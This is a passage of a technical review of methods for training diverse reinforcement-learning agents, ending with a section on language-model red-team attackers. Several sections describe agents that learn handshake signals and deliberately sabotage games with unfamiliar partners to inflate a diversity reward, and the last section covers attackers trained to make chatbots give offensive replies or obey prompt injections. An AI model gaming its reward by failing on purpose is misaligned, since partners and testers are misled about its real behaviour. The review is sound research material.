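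A permanent diversity bonus can give a strange but poor strategy the highest total reward. RSPO avoids this by dropping the novelty reward once all the agent's runs pass the novelty test, after which the agent trains on the task alone. Early in training, most runs may fail the test, and without the novelty reward the agent would learn almost nothing from them.

The usual novelty reward is $-\log\pi_j(a\mid s)$, which is higher when the finished policy $\pi_j$ is less likely to take action $a$ in state $s$. Zhou and colleagues preferred this to KL divergence, which also rewards a policy for making its own actions less random. For harder tasks, they added a second reward. They trained a network to predict the task rewards that a finished policy receives, and rewarded the new policy wherever the prediction was wrong, since large errors suggest that the finished policy seldom went there.

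This second reward mattered in Monster-Hunt, a game for two agents on a five-by-five grid. Eating apples is safe. Meeting the monster together earns each agent 5, but an agent that meets it alone loses 2. Across 20 policies, ordinary training with restarts and DIPG both found only apple-eating. With surprising actions as its only novelty reward, RSPO also found pairs of agents that waited for the monster in a corner or along an edge. Because the agents could wait in many places, it could keep finding strategies that were only trivially new. Only the version with both novelty rewards found the best strategy, in which the agents stay together and chase the monster.

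In another test, an agent started among four randomly placed targets, and the smallest targets gave slightly more reward. RSPO found all four within four policies. DIPG usually found all four when the targets stayed in place, but it did no better than restarts when they moved between runs.

### Identical play with a near-perfect score

RSPO's filter can wrongly count a detour as a new strategy. In the room example, the detour to the left exit has a surprise of about 8.6 because it contains two unlikely diagonal steps, so it passes the threshold of 5.

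Zhou and colleagues found much the same problem with another action-based measure when they tested RSPO on StarCraft II, a battle game. On one map, two large walking machines face 64 small attackers. RSPO found six winning strategies in six attempts, with win rates from 84 to 100 per cent. In one strategy, the machines fired from a cliff while the enemies wandered below. In another, one machine blocked a mountain pass while the other shot from behind it.

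The researchers decided which strategies were distinct by watching recordings. They also scored populations of four with DvD's determinant, adapted to compare action probabilities. The maximum score is 1.

| Training method | Visibly distinct strategies | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
| Independent training | 1 | 0.981 |
| Trained together, with a reward for surprising actions | 2 | 1.000 |
| DvD | 3 | 1.000 |
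| RSPO | 4 | 1.000 |

Four policies that looked the same scored 0.981. Zhou and colleagues suggest that small differences in timing explain the score. A unit that attacks and then moves looks just like one that moves and then attacks, but their action probabilities differ at every step. The determinant penalises exact duplicates, as DvD's designers intended, but these policies weren't exact duplicates.

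Counting strategies by eye also has problems. In a separate comparison on the same map, the researchers counted two strategies from independent training instead of one. The difference may come from different training runs, but a reader can't easily check how they told strategies apart.

### Comparing the states that policies reach

Fu and colleagues, who include two of RSPO's developers, turned this objection into a general argument. In one of their examples, three agents cross a five-by-five grid from the top left to the bottom right. Two zigzag along the diagonal, one stepping right first and the other stepping down first, while the third follows the edge. Most people would call the zigzags similar and the edge route different.

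A measure that counts how often two policies choose different actions gives the opposite result. The two zigzags repeatedly meet on the diagonal and leave it in different directions, so they choose different actions half the time. A zigzag and the edge route differ only at the start, which gives a score of one eighth. KL divergence is infinite for both pairs.

Measures based on visited states count only overlap, as in the room with distant exits. So on the grid, a route right beside another gets the same similarity score as a route on the far side.

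In a more realistic example from football, one player dribbles towards the goal while a teammate stands idle at the back. If the idle player's policy starts choosing random actions, an action-based score can become very high even though the attack hasn't changed. Training that rewards this score may teach the idle player to make pointless movements.

Fu and colleagues propose comparing how far apart the states are:

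$$D(\pi_i,\pi_j)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,s')\sim\gamma}\big[g(d(s,s'))\big].$$

The rule $\gamma$ pairs states visited by one policy with states visited by the other, $d$ is the distance between the states in a pair, and $g$ is an increasing function. The resulting system, State-based Intrinsic-reward Policy Optimization (SIPO), was tested in two versions.

One version uses the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that one agent's visited states must be moved to match the other's. In the room with exits fifty steps away, it gives about the same distances as comparing positions at matching moments, but waiting affects it less. An agent that waits ten steps before walking left is about four squares from one that leaves immediately, compared with nine when positions are compared at matching moments. The wait still adds more distance than a one-row detour.

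To turn this distance into a reward, SIPO trains a network to give high scores to the states the new policy visits and low scores to those a finished policy visits. The score can change only so quickly between nearby states, which keeps the network from scoring two almost identical sets of states very differently. The new policy then gets a larger reward in states with high scores.

The other version penalises a state for its similarity to states that a finished policy visited:

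$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = -\frac1H\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\!\left[\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert s-s'\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\right],$$

where $H$ is the length of a run. This is less of a break with DIPG than it appears. Apart from scaling, it is the last term of the MMD formula with a bell-curve similarity, so it also stops distinguishing between distances once they are several times larger than $\sigma$. In their experiments, Fu and colleagues even gave DIPG the same $\sigma$ and the same description of each state. Any advantage of this version over DIPG therefore probably has more to do with how SIPO enforces the difference.

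### A floor under difference instead of return

DOMiNO maximises diversity and sets a minimum return. SIPO does the reverse:

$$\max_{\pi_i} J(\pi_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(\pi_i,\pi_j)\ge\delta\ \text{ for every finished policy } j,$$

where $J$ is the return. Each finished policy has its own Lagrange multiplier, between 0 and 10, which rises while the new policy is too close to that finished policy. SIPO therefore accepts strategies that pay much less than the best one, which a floor on return would exclude.

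The minimum distance $\delta$ has no natural unit. Fu and colleagues trained two policies without any constraint, measured the distance between these similar policies, and set $\delta$ to 1.2 or 1.4 times that distance. Policies therefore count as different if they are somewhat further apart than policies from two ordinary training runs. This standard is useful to a tester but not very demanding.

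### In turn or together

When policies are trained one after another to differ, an early one can rule out the good options for later ones. Suppose behaviour is a position on a line. Positions −1, 0 and 1 give rewards of 10, 11 and 10, and every other position gives 1. If two policies must be at least 2 apart, training them together can place them at −1 and 1, for a total reward of 20. Training them one after another puts the first at 0, where the reward is highest, so the second gets only 1 and the total is 12.

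Fu and colleagues proved that halving the required distance removes this disadvantage. Policies trained one after another with a minimum distance of $\delta/2$ earn at least as much in total as the best population trained together with a minimum distance of $\delta$. In the example, a minimum distance of 1 allows positions 0 and 1, for a total of 21.

The proof is by contradiction. If the joint population earned more in total, there would be some number $N$ for which its best $N$ policies all earned more than the $N$th policy trained in turn. Training in turn would have produced one of those $N$ if the distance requirement had permitted it, so each must lie within $\delta/2$ of one of the $N-1$ policies already finished. At least two of them must then be close to the same finished policy, which puts them less than $\delta$ apart. But policies in the joint population must be at least $\delta$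 apart.

The guarantee assumes that training finds the best allowed policy every time and that $D$ is a true distance, so the distance between two policies is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. The Wasserstein distance is a true distance, but RSPO's surprise score and SIPO's similarity version are not, because neither gives two identical policies a distance of zero.

In practice, training often fails to find the best policy. Fu and colleagues argue that this favours training policies one after another rather than together, because there are fewer constraints to satisfy at once. They tested both approaches on a simple navigation task with several landmarks, where reaching any landmark gave a reward of 1. With five landmarks, policies trained one after another found 4.5 of them on average, while the same number of policies trained together found 2.2. Training together worked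 only with very little random exploration; with more, it became unstable or too slow. In football with eleven players a side, it needed more than the 24 gigabytes of graphics memory available.

These problems may come as much from the implementation as from training strategies together. *DGPO* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) trained its strategies simultaneously in one shared network, as DOMiNO does. Each strategy earned a diversity reward for reaching states where a classifier could tell it apart from the strategy most similar to it. On two tasks in which agents had to spread out, both DGPO and RSPO found all the solutions, but DGPO was over 1.7 times as fast on the easy task and 15 times as fast on the hard one as RSPO, which has to start again for each strategy. Training strategies one after another still lets a tester stop once further policies show nothing new.

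### Counting strategies in football

Fu and colleagues tested SIPO most thoroughly in three scenarios from Google Research Football, a simulated game. In one, three attackers face a defender and a goalkeeper. The other two, a counter-attack and a corner kick, have eleven players a side. Each method trained four policies, and the table shows how many were distinct, averaged over three runs.

| Method | 3 against 1 | Counter-attack | Corner |
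|---|---|---|---|
| SIPO, Wasserstein | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| SIPO, similarity | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| DIPG | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| RSPO | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| DvD | 3.0 | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| Independent training | 2.7 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

SIPO's lead over independent training was small in the three-attacker game and clearer in the other two. RSPO found fewer strategies than independent training in two of the three games, although its settings came from StarCraft and may not have suited football. When the researchers trained ten policies in the three-attacker game, SIPO's Wasserstein version found 5.7 strategies, DIPG 3.7 and RSPO 2.3. They gave no result for ten independently trained policies, which would have been the most informative comparison.

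A program counted the strategies. At each moment of a winning attack, it recorded which attacker was nearest the ball, ignoring moments when the ball was between players, and then removed repeats. Two policies counted as the same strategy if they produced the same sequence of players. This is more objective than judging by eye, but it still depends on a choice about which differences matter. For example, policies that pass between the same players in the same order count as one strategy even if they use different parts of the field.

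Fu and colleagues report six distinct strategies in the three-attacker game and four in each of the eleven-player scenarios. These counts come from selected runs and are not averages. To illustrate the six strategies, Fu and colleagues show seven policies from one run. They describe two as using a quick pass and shot, and two as using a "one-two", in which a player passes, runs past the defender and receives the ball back. The seven policies therefore use at most five different tactics, so the count of six apparently also depends on which players were involved.

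Not all of the strategies were good. The four counter-attacks won 48, 44, 55 and 17 per cent of the time, and the results for the weakest varied widely.

The component tests suggest that SIPO's distance measure explains only part of its success. In the three-attacker game, replacing the Wasserstein reward with RSPO's surprise score lowered the count only from 3.0 to 2.7. Keeping the Wasserstein reward but holding the multiplier constant lowered the count to 1.0, and using RSPO's filter instead of a multiplier lowered it to 1.3. The measure mattered more with eleven players, where the surprise score lowered the count from 3.0 to 2.3 in the counter-attack and to 1.7 in the corner. This fits the idle-player example, since a larger team has more players whose actions don't affect the attack.

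In a separate experiment with a simulated humanoid, Fu and colleagues measured variety by comparing the twisting forces at the joints. SIPO was not directly rewarded for varying these forces, which they had left out of its description of each state. The Wasserstein version of SIPO scored 0.71, RSPO 0.53, DvD 0.40 and DIPG 0.12. Their own version of DOMiNO scored only 0.01, despite efforts to tune it. SIPO's extra variety came with a substantially lower average return of 3,763, compared with 5,299 for ordinary PPO.

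### When state distance misleads

Distances between states can also mislead. Fu and colleagues point out that if a state includes many irrelevant details, policies can differ in those details while behaving alike. For football, they gave SIPO only the positions and velocities of the attackers and the ball. SIPO's Wasserstein version still found three strategies when they added as many random numbers to the state as it had real measurements. But random noise is an easy test, because no policy can control it. A detail that the agent can change without affecting play, such as where an idle player stands, is a greater danger.

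Their evaluation ran into this problem. They first scored football populations by state entropy, which measures how widely the visited states are spread. In the counter-attack, an independently trained population that kept passing to the same player scored 0.0397, higher than the 0.0378 scored by a SIPO population with four different passing patterns. Shooting from slightly different places changed the players' positions a lot, while an extra pass between nearby players hardly changed them. The researchers then counted passing routes instead.

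Even a perfect distance measure can't reward a strategy that the agent never tries, so Braun and colleagues search over whole movements before training policies. They point out that most earlier research used walking or navigation tasks, where small random changes to an agent's actions are enough to find other strategies. In a task where a robot arm had to push a cube as far as possible, only their method produced pushes in four different directions. The other methods tended to vary minor details, such as which way the cube was facing when it left the table.

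Those policies did differ, and a measure that included the cube's orientation would have scored them as different. RSPO and SIPO could have the same difficulty, because they can discourage a new policy from repeating an old solution, but the policy still has to find another one.

### Different for what purpose?

This makes it hard to compare results across studies. *Beyond Reward Maximization*, a 2026 workshop paper, argues that reinforcement learning has no general standard for measuring the diversity of trajectories, because researchers designed the existing measures to guide exploration during training, not to compare finished agents. It proposes a version of the Vendi Score that accounts for the order of visited states, and finds that this version ranks agents more sensibly than standard measures in simple environments with a known number of solutions. *VendiRL* (2025) also points to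 a lack of benchmarks and objective measures, but uses the Vendi Score to let the user choose the kind of diversity.

That choice depends on the purpose, and each measure criticised above is reasonable for some purpose. Someone who wants a robot to explore a building can compare the rooms it visits. A football coach would care about passing routes, and a viewer about what the players visibly do. Cross-play suits agents that must work with partners, as long as they don't raise their scores by deliberately failing with unfamiliar partners (self-sabotage). Even whether an agent attacks before or after moving could matter to a tester looking for a fault in how the game handles the order of commands.

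Stating the purpose before training also makes the results more credible. Counting passing routes was probably a better test of football tactics than state entropy, but Fu and colleagues adopted it after seeing the state entropy scores.

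## Cooperative agents rewarded for being incompatible

When agents have to work with partners, cross-play scores can stand in for a distance measure. If two trained teams swap members and still do as well as before, the differences between them don't matter to a partner. If they do badly, the teams must be behaving differently. Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023), in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, built a training method on this idea, called LIPO. Each team $A$ in a population tries to maximise

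$$J_{SP}(\pi_A)-\lambda\,\max_{B\neq A}J_{XP}(\pi_A,\pi_B).$$

Here $J_{SP}$ is team $A$'s average return in self-play, when its own members play together, and $J_{XP}$ is its return in cross-play with team $B$. The maximum selects the team that $A$ works with best, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for working well with that team.

This avoids some of the trouble with measures based on states and actions. An idle footballer who starts moving at random changes neither score, so the team gets no reward for it. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) gives an example from Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks make soup together. Two teams may divide the work in the same way but walk different routes around the kitchen. A measure based on actions counts them as different, although a cook could switch teams without anyone noticing.

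Sarkar and colleagues also built a game that shows the advantage of using a cross-play penalty in training. Two players each choose left or right three times without seeing the other's choices. They earn a reward S whenever the first player starts with left and the second finishes with left, which happens in a quarter of random games. Another reward, G, requires one exact sequence of six choices, which random play produces once in 64 games. When two teams were trained to differ in their action probabilities, both almost always settled on S, because there are many ways to earn it. With a cross-play penalty, a second team that also earned S would gain nothing overall, because its cross-play score would cancel its self-play score, and the second team consistently learned G instead.

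### What incompatibility proves

In LIPO, two teams are compatible if their cross-play return is at least as high as their self-play return (Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani, *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, 2025). Charakorn and colleagues prove that incompatible policies are not similar.

As a simple example, suppose two policies would choose different actions only once in a thousand steps. In a game of 100 steps, swapping one for the other leaves at least 90 per cent of games unchanged. If scores can't be negative, the average can fall by at most a tenth of the highest possible score. A bigger fall therefore proves that the policies differ more often than that. But it doesn't show what kind of difference it is, and in a long game a very small difference can cause a fall that large.

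Policies can differ and still be compatible, like the cooks who take different routes. Charakorn and colleagues therefore added a small reward for variation within each team. In a game with four landmarks, four LIPO teams found all the landmarks with or without this reward, but the agents' paths varied more with it.

LIPO found more solutions than the methods it was compared with, including some with lower rewards than the best. In a version of Overcooked with several recipes, LIPO was used to train eight teams. Two preferred chopped lettuce, two preferred tomato and carrot salad, and the other four each had a different preference. The duplicates may have been incompatible in some less visible way, but LIPO's objective can also favour real duplicates. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) describes a game with four worthwhile strategies, each heading for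 a different corner. With a weight of $\alpha$ on cross-play, the objective is $36-48\alpha$ for a population that covers all four corners. For a population that covers only two corners, with two teams for each, it is $40-40\alpha$, which is higher at every positive weight.

### Handshakes

A team can also lower its cross-play score by failing on purpose. To do this without hurting its self-play score, it needs a way to recognise an unfamiliar partner.

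In an example from Sarkar and colleagues, a cook begins with a signal, which they call a handshake, by putting a plate in a strange place. A teammate who has learned the same signal picks the plate up, which takes little time. A cook from another team ignores the plate and keeps fetching onions. When the first cook sees that the plate hasn't moved, it sabotages the game. The two teams may cook in the same way after the handshake, but their low cross-play score makes them look diverse. LIPO's theorem still holds, because a saboteur does behave differently from the other teams.

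Sabotage can even earn a higher total than a real difference in strategy. Suppose good cooking scores 10 and $\lambda$ is 0.5. A team that copies an existing one also scores 10 in cross-play, so its total is $10 - 0.5 \times 10 = 5$. A team that divides the work differently might score 2 in cross-play, for a total of $10 - 0.5 \times 2 = 9$. A team that copies the existing strategy but loses 0.2 to a handshake and scores nothing in cross-play has a total of 9.8.

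Sarkar and colleagues' derivation of the cross-play penalty shows what goes wrong. They want a set of teams that includes a good match for any partner who may turn up. Adding team $n$ to a set $D$ raises the average score of the best match by at least

$$p(\pi_n)\Big[J(\pi_n,\pi_n)-\max_{\pi^*\in D}J(\pi_n,\pi^*)\Big],$$

where $p(\pi_n)$ is the probability that a future partner will play as team $n$ does. The bracket is LIPO's objective with $\lambda=1$. Sabotage makes the bracket larger, but hardly any real partner would behave that way, so $p(\pi_n)$ is close to zero and the set is barely more useful than before. Cross-play training leaves $p(\pi_n)$ out.

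Charakorn and colleagues acknowledged that LIPO gives agents an incentive to act adversarially towards anyone who behaves differently, and that such agents might not suit human partners. They hoped that an agent trained with these partners would still learn to adapt to whoever it played with. That seems plausible if the partner insists on its own recipe, but adapting doesn't help if the partner is trying to lose.

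### Hiding the partner's identity in Hanabi

In *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023) measured how often agents did this. In the card game Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own, and exchange a limited number of hints about colour and rank. They try to stack the cards of each colour in order and can score up to 25, but three wrong plays end the game with a score of zero.

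Cui and colleagues took four existing players and trained new agents to be incompatible with each. In their baseline method, a simplified LIPO, the new agent played with copies of itself in three quarters of its games and with the existing player in the rest, where the reward was reversed. These agents scored about 23.9 with themselves and almost zero with the player they were trained against. They also played cards that the hints had already shown to be unplayable, and Cui and colleagues counted each such play as sabotage.

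Their own method, ADVERSITY, keeps an agent from using the earlier moves to work out who its partner is. At each turn, the training program generates a set of hidden cards that fits what the agent can see. It usually treats the earlier moves as those of a less advanced version of the new agent, lets a copy of the current agent respond, and rewards success. The rest of the time, it treats the same moves as the existing player's, lets that player respond, and reverses the reward. The agent has to choose its action without knowing which case applies. Throwing away a card usually loses points, so the agent does better by giving a signal that its copy will understand and the existing player will misread.

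| Existing player | Score with LIPO-style agent | Sabotages per game | Score with ADVERSITY agent | Sabotages per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Bot (prefers rank hints) | 0.00 | 2.36 | 1.94 | 0.06 |
| Color Bot (prefers colour hints) | 0.01 | 1.14 | 2.98 | 0.10 |
| Clone Bot (imitates human games) | 0.00 | 2.17 | 7.48 | 0.05 |
| OBL (avoids arbitrary signals) | 0.00 | 2.04 | 9.07 | 0.09 |

ADVERSITY agents made these bad plays about as often as an ordinary agent, which makes them 0.06 times a game by mistake or as a gamble. They also scored about 24 in self-play, so the change did not make them less skilled. The baseline agents have lower cross-play scores, so they look more diverse by LIPO's standard, but a score of exactly zero is a warning sign in Hanabi because it means the team lost all three lives.

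Results with other partners are better evidence of a real difference. The agents that ADVERSITY trained to be incompatible with Rank Bot used colour hints to point out playable cards. One of them scored about 20 with Color Bot, despite never having trained with it, while the corresponding baseline agent scored about 1. ADVERSITY also reduced the reward for incompatibility in stages and trained the final version of each agent without it. The agents remained incompatible with Rank Bot, so the incompatibility didn't depend on continued reward.

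ADVERSITY needs a great deal of computing and a game in which players take turns, see each other's actions, and have some information hidden from them. In Overcooked, both cooks can see the whole kitchen, so the program has no hidden information to reimagine.

### Switching partners in mid-game

Sarkar and colleagues wanted a method that would work in fully visible games. Their system, CoMeDi, trains teams one after another and adds a third kind of game, called mixed-play. At each step of the opening phase, the program chooses at random whether each player's action comes from the new team or from an older one. At a random moment and without warning, the new team takes over both players. The agents then earn the ordinary reward for the rest of the game. The loss for a new team is

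$$-J(\pi_n,\pi_n)+\alpha J(\pi_n,\pi^*)-\beta J_M(\pi_n,\pi^*),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the older team that it works with best and $J_M$ is the return from the second phase of mixed-play. An ignored plate no longer proves that the partner is a stranger, because a proper teammate may be about to take over. If $\beta$ is large enough, sabotage costs more than it earns.

One test of this used a game in which two players stand on a beam with five positions. Each player has two turns and must move one or two positions on each. The players score by landing on the same position, up to a maximum of 2 points, and stepping off the beam ends the game with a penalty. The first team tended to break ties by moving right, so a useful second team would break them by moving left.

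| Weight on mixed-play, $\beta$ | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play games with a step off the beam | Score with a left-moving player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | −0.39 | 16% | 1.13 |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0.10 | 0% | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0% | 1.38 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.63 | 0% | 1.23 |

Without mixed-play, the second team had the lowest cross-play score, partly because its games with the first team sometimes ended with a player stepping off the beam. With a mixed-play weight of 0.5, the second team played perfectly with itself and did best with the left-moving player. With a weight of 1, it followed the same path as the first team in 24 per cent of games, so too much mixed-play can entirely remove the difference between the teams.

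Sarkar and colleagues then trained an Overcooked agent on eight CoMeDi teams and had 25 people play with it. In a ring-shaped kitchen where the cooks easily block each other, people scored an average of 3.68 with this agent, 2.48 with an agent trained on eight teams produced without mixed-play, and 2.08 with an ordinary self-play agent. The average with an expert human partner was 3.25. The gap between 3.68 and 2.48 suggests that training with partners who act in good faith produces a much better agent.

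Mixed-play requires many extra games. Loo and colleagues replaced it with a learned model of the environment, in which a team continues in self-play from positions that arose in cross-play. This gives the agents the same reason as mixed-play does to keep cooperating after a strange opening. The amount of real play grows in proportion to the number of teams, rather than faster as it does with LIPO and CoMeDi.

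### Sabotage without a handshake

ADVERSITY and mixed-play both work by making it harder to tell partners apart. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) showed that agents can sabotage a game without recognising their partners. In one of its examples, player X chooses a row of a table, player Y chooses a column, and both receive the number in the cell where they meet.

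| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

There are two good teams, one that plays A and C and one that plays B and E. Each scores 1 in self-play, and both mixed pairs score 0. If the column player in the first team switches from C to D, the team's self-play score drops to 0.9 and the mixed pair B and D scores −1. If the two mixed scores are added together, the first team's total under LIPO's objective changes from 1 to $0.9+\lambda$, so the switch increases this total whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.1.

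D is a worse choice than C against either row, so the player has only found a worse version of the same strategy. As with RePPO's negative task weight, a policy can earn more reward by playing worse. Hiding the partner's identity doesn't help, because the player chooses D with everyone. A smaller $\lambda$ would help, but a game like Overcooked has no simple payoff table from which to read the safe limit on $\lambda$.

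Lauffer and colleagues' main example gives both teams an option of this kind. It has two rows, A and B, and four columns, C to F. The sensible teams are A with C and B with F. Training for high self-play scores and low cross-play scores instead leads to A with D and B with E, which score 0.9 in self-play and −1 in cross-play. D and E are worse than the alternatives whatever the partner does. According to Lauffer and colleagues, ADVERSITY and CoMeDi reach the same bad solution because each player has only one observation, with nothing in it to disguise.

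Their remedy is to require every policy to be rational, meaning that it is the best possible response to at least one partner. In symbols, policy $\pi_i$ is allowed only if

$$\exists\,\pi'_{-i}\ \text{such that}\ \pi_i\in \mathrm{BR}(\pi'_{-i}),$$

where $\mathrm{BR}(\pi'_{-i})$ is the set of policies that earn the most with partner $\pi'_{-i}$. In the game above, C is the best response to A, and E is the best response to B. D is not the best response to A, to B or to any mixture of the two, so the rule excludes it.

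### Teaching agents to differ without paying them to fail

Checking every possible partner during training would be impractical, so Lauffer and colleagues designed Rational Policy Gradient (RPG) to meet the requirement indirectly. Each agent gets its own training partner, called a manipulator, and the two play in a separate copy of the game. There, the agent is trained only to score as well as it can. The manipulator is trained to make the agents score well in self-play and badly in cross-play, which it can do only by changing how it plays and therefore what its agent learns.

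If $\theta$ stands for an agent's weights and $\theta^M$ for its manipulator's, the two updates are roughly

$$\theta'=\theta+a\,\nabla_\theta U(\theta,\theta^M),\qquad \theta^M\leftarrow\theta^M+b\,\nabla_{\theta^M}O(\theta'),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are step sizes. The first is an ordinary learning step, which raises the agent's return $U$ with its manipulator. In the second, the program measures the diversity objective $O$ after all the agents have taken that step, and works out how a change in the manipulator would have altered the result. This is called opponent shaping: one learner chooses its behaviour for its effect on what another learns. A manipulator that plays A teaches its partner to play C, and one that plays B teaches E. Neither has a way to make D the most rewarding choice. The researchers discard the manipulators after training.

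An agent trained only with its manipulator may fail with an unfamiliar partner just because the situation is new. RPG therefore includes a small amount of training with the other agents. Weights of 0.05 to 0.1 on this training worked better for finding different strategies, and weights of 0.1 to 0.2 worked better for producing agents that work with many partners. If the weight is too large, the manipulators lose their influence.

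RPG doesn't guarantee rational behaviour, because each agent takes small steps towards a better response and may never reach the best one. RPG also took about three times as long as the same diversity training without manipulators, and it needed large batches of experience because its estimates of the manipulators' influence are noisy.

### When no difference remains

Lauffer and colleagues compared the methods in a cramped Overcooked kitchen. Agents trained without any protection against sabotage scored 240 in self-play and 1.25 in cross-play, and CoMeDi's agents scored 220 and 2. Recordings showed these agents standing in front of the plate dispenser so that an unfamiliar partner couldn't serve anything, yet both results would count as a great success by LIPO's standard. RPG's agents scored 240 in both self-play and cross-play.

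The result shows that RPG's agents didn't sabotage each other, but Lauffer and colleagues' conclusion that this kitchen contains very little real diversity seems too strong. In the same kitchen, another version of RPG found a partner that walks anticlockwise, while an ordinary self-play agent expects both cooks to go clockwise. The two scored only 4.6 together. Going anticlockwise is a sensible convention that is incompatible with the usual one. RPG's agents may have scored 240 in cross-play because they had practised with each other and so learned to handle both conventions.

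STORM, a game in which two agents collect red and green coins, gives clearer evidence that RPG can find a difference and keep it. When the agents meet, the game draws one of each agent's coins at random, and both earn 1 point if the colours match. RPG's two teams learned to collect different colours. In cross-play, the agents started with opposite colours, detected the mismatch, and picked up a matching coin to earn a partial reward. CoMeDi's agents drove the cross-play score to zero, but RPG's result shows that teams can differ without this. The researchers then added a penalty of 0.1 for every step that either agent spent in one corner. CoMeDi's agents learned to incur the penalty by going there when they played with another team, while RPG's agents avoided the corner.

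### Finding partners that expose a fault

RPG can also search for weaknesses in a finished agent. A simple attacker, trained only to lower the target's score, can easily succeed in a cooperative game by doing nothing. Lauffer and colleagues showed this in a version of STORM where the agents can't see each other's positions. The simple attacker collected no coins, and every target scored zero. We can't learn anything about the targets from those scores, since no agent could have scored with that partner.

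They tried two alternatives. One was an attacker that learns from a manipulator, as in RPG, to lower the target's score. The other also used regret, which is the score a second, freely learning agent gets with the attacker minus the score the target gets with it. Regret can be high only if another agent can work with the attacker.

| How the target was trained | Score in training | Simple attacker | RPG attacker | RPG attacker with regret |
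|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| RPG, for diversity | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| RPG, against attackers | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| RPG, against attackers with regret | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The RPG attacker without regret barely affected the self-play agent, but the regret attacker found a partner with whom the same agent scored only 0.16. A rational attacker's failure to find a weakness is therefore weak evidence that the target is sound. Training against attackers protected the target, especially when the attackers used regret, but training for diversity didn't.

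The anticlockwise cook exposes a fault that a developer can act on. The self-play agent fails because it has learned only one way around the kitchen, and training with partners who go the other way should help. A developer learns much less from a cook who blocks the plate dispenser.

### Failures that the reward created

Cui and colleagues suggest that agents trained to differ could help test software, by finding new ways to break a feature or by simulating different users. Their own baseline shows the danger that the training reward itself may cause the failures these agents reveal. Suppose a company trains ten varied copies of a cooking robot, rewarding them for doing badly with strangers, and finds that nine refuse to hand a plate to an unfamiliar person. The robot it plans to sell never had that reward and may never behave that way, even though the fault looks alarmingly common among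 the copies.

A tester can check for this by removing the diversity reward, continuing training on the task alone, and seeing whether the failure persists, as the incompatibility in Hanabi did. A second check is to train a fresh partner with the suspect copy. If even that partner can't score, the copy is probably refusing to cooperate. But a copy with a handshake would pass, because the new partner could learn it, so the tester also has to watch what the copy does when a partner doesn't answer the signal.

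Requiring policies to be rational is useful, but the formal definition still allows some sabotage. In one Overcooked layout, a cook depends on a partner to pass the onions. If the partner never passes any, the score is zero whatever the cook does, so every policy is a best response and counts as rational, including one that blocks the plates. RPG is unlikely to teach such sabotage in practice, since an agent learns nothing from a partner with whom every action scores zero.

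The filter can also exclude failures that matter. People make mistakes that are not the best response to anyone, such as putting a plate in the wrong place, and a cooking robot should cope with them. Self-sabotage is a problem when a tester wants partners or copies that are honestly trying to do the task, but a hostile user is supposed to want the target to fail. Lauffer and colleagues point out that the rationality requirement changes nothing in a zero-sum game, where one side's loss is the other's gain, because doing as much damage as possible is already the attacker's best response.

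Even genuinely different ways of playing may be rare among real partners. Sarkar and colleagues used a classifier to compare their human games with the play of the eight CoMeDi teams. Of the 2,349 moments it could assign to one team with more than 50 per cent confidence, half matched the first team, which came from ordinary self-play. Three of the other seven teams matched practically none. A study of 25 people can't rule out that others would play like those three teams, but a tester with limited time would have good reason to start with the other five.

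## How a language-model attacker narrows as it learns

A language model trained by reinforcement learning to attack another model tends to learn only one or two ways of making its target fail. Self-sabotage isn't a concern in this setting.

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early case of this narrowing. One model wrote questions for a chatbot, and a classifier judged whether the replies were offensive. Before training, 3.7 per cent of the questions drew an offensive reply. Reinforcement learning raised this to over 40 per cent, but 78 per cent of the questions then contained the same word. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model kept the questions more varied, but fewer of them drew offensive replies.

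In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained attackers with and without a diversity reward. Without it, the attacker in one experiment wrote the same prompt in 61 of 100 samples. In another experiment, the attacker's prompts consisted almost entirely of two repeated words and never drew a toxic reply, whereas attackers trained with the diversity reward succeeded 31 per cent of the time.

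### Every success earns the same

Many recent attackers learn by Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this method, in which a model writes a group of responses to the same prompt. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Using the group average instead of PPO's critic saves a lot of computation.

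Suppose an attacker writes 16 attacks aimed at the same harmful request, and four of them work. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure 0, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58, whatever strategy the attack used. If three of the successes use one strategy and the fourth uses another, the common strategy gets three times as much reinforcement in total, so it will probably be even more common in the next group. This is the same feedback as in the room with two exits. If all 16 attacks succeed, every advantage is zero, so training doesn't push an attacker that always wins with one strategy to try another.

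Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by the share of the group that reached the same outcome, which would give the two strategies the same total reward. But a program would then have to decide which attacks count as the same, which is much harder for prompts than for exits.

GRPO normally includes a KL penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) argue in *PISmith* that this penalty is a poor way to keep an attacker varied. It encourages more random output, but it also pulls the attacker back towards a general-purpose model that has little skill at attacking. They replace the penalty with a bonus for randomness alone.

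### Training the attacker and defender in turn

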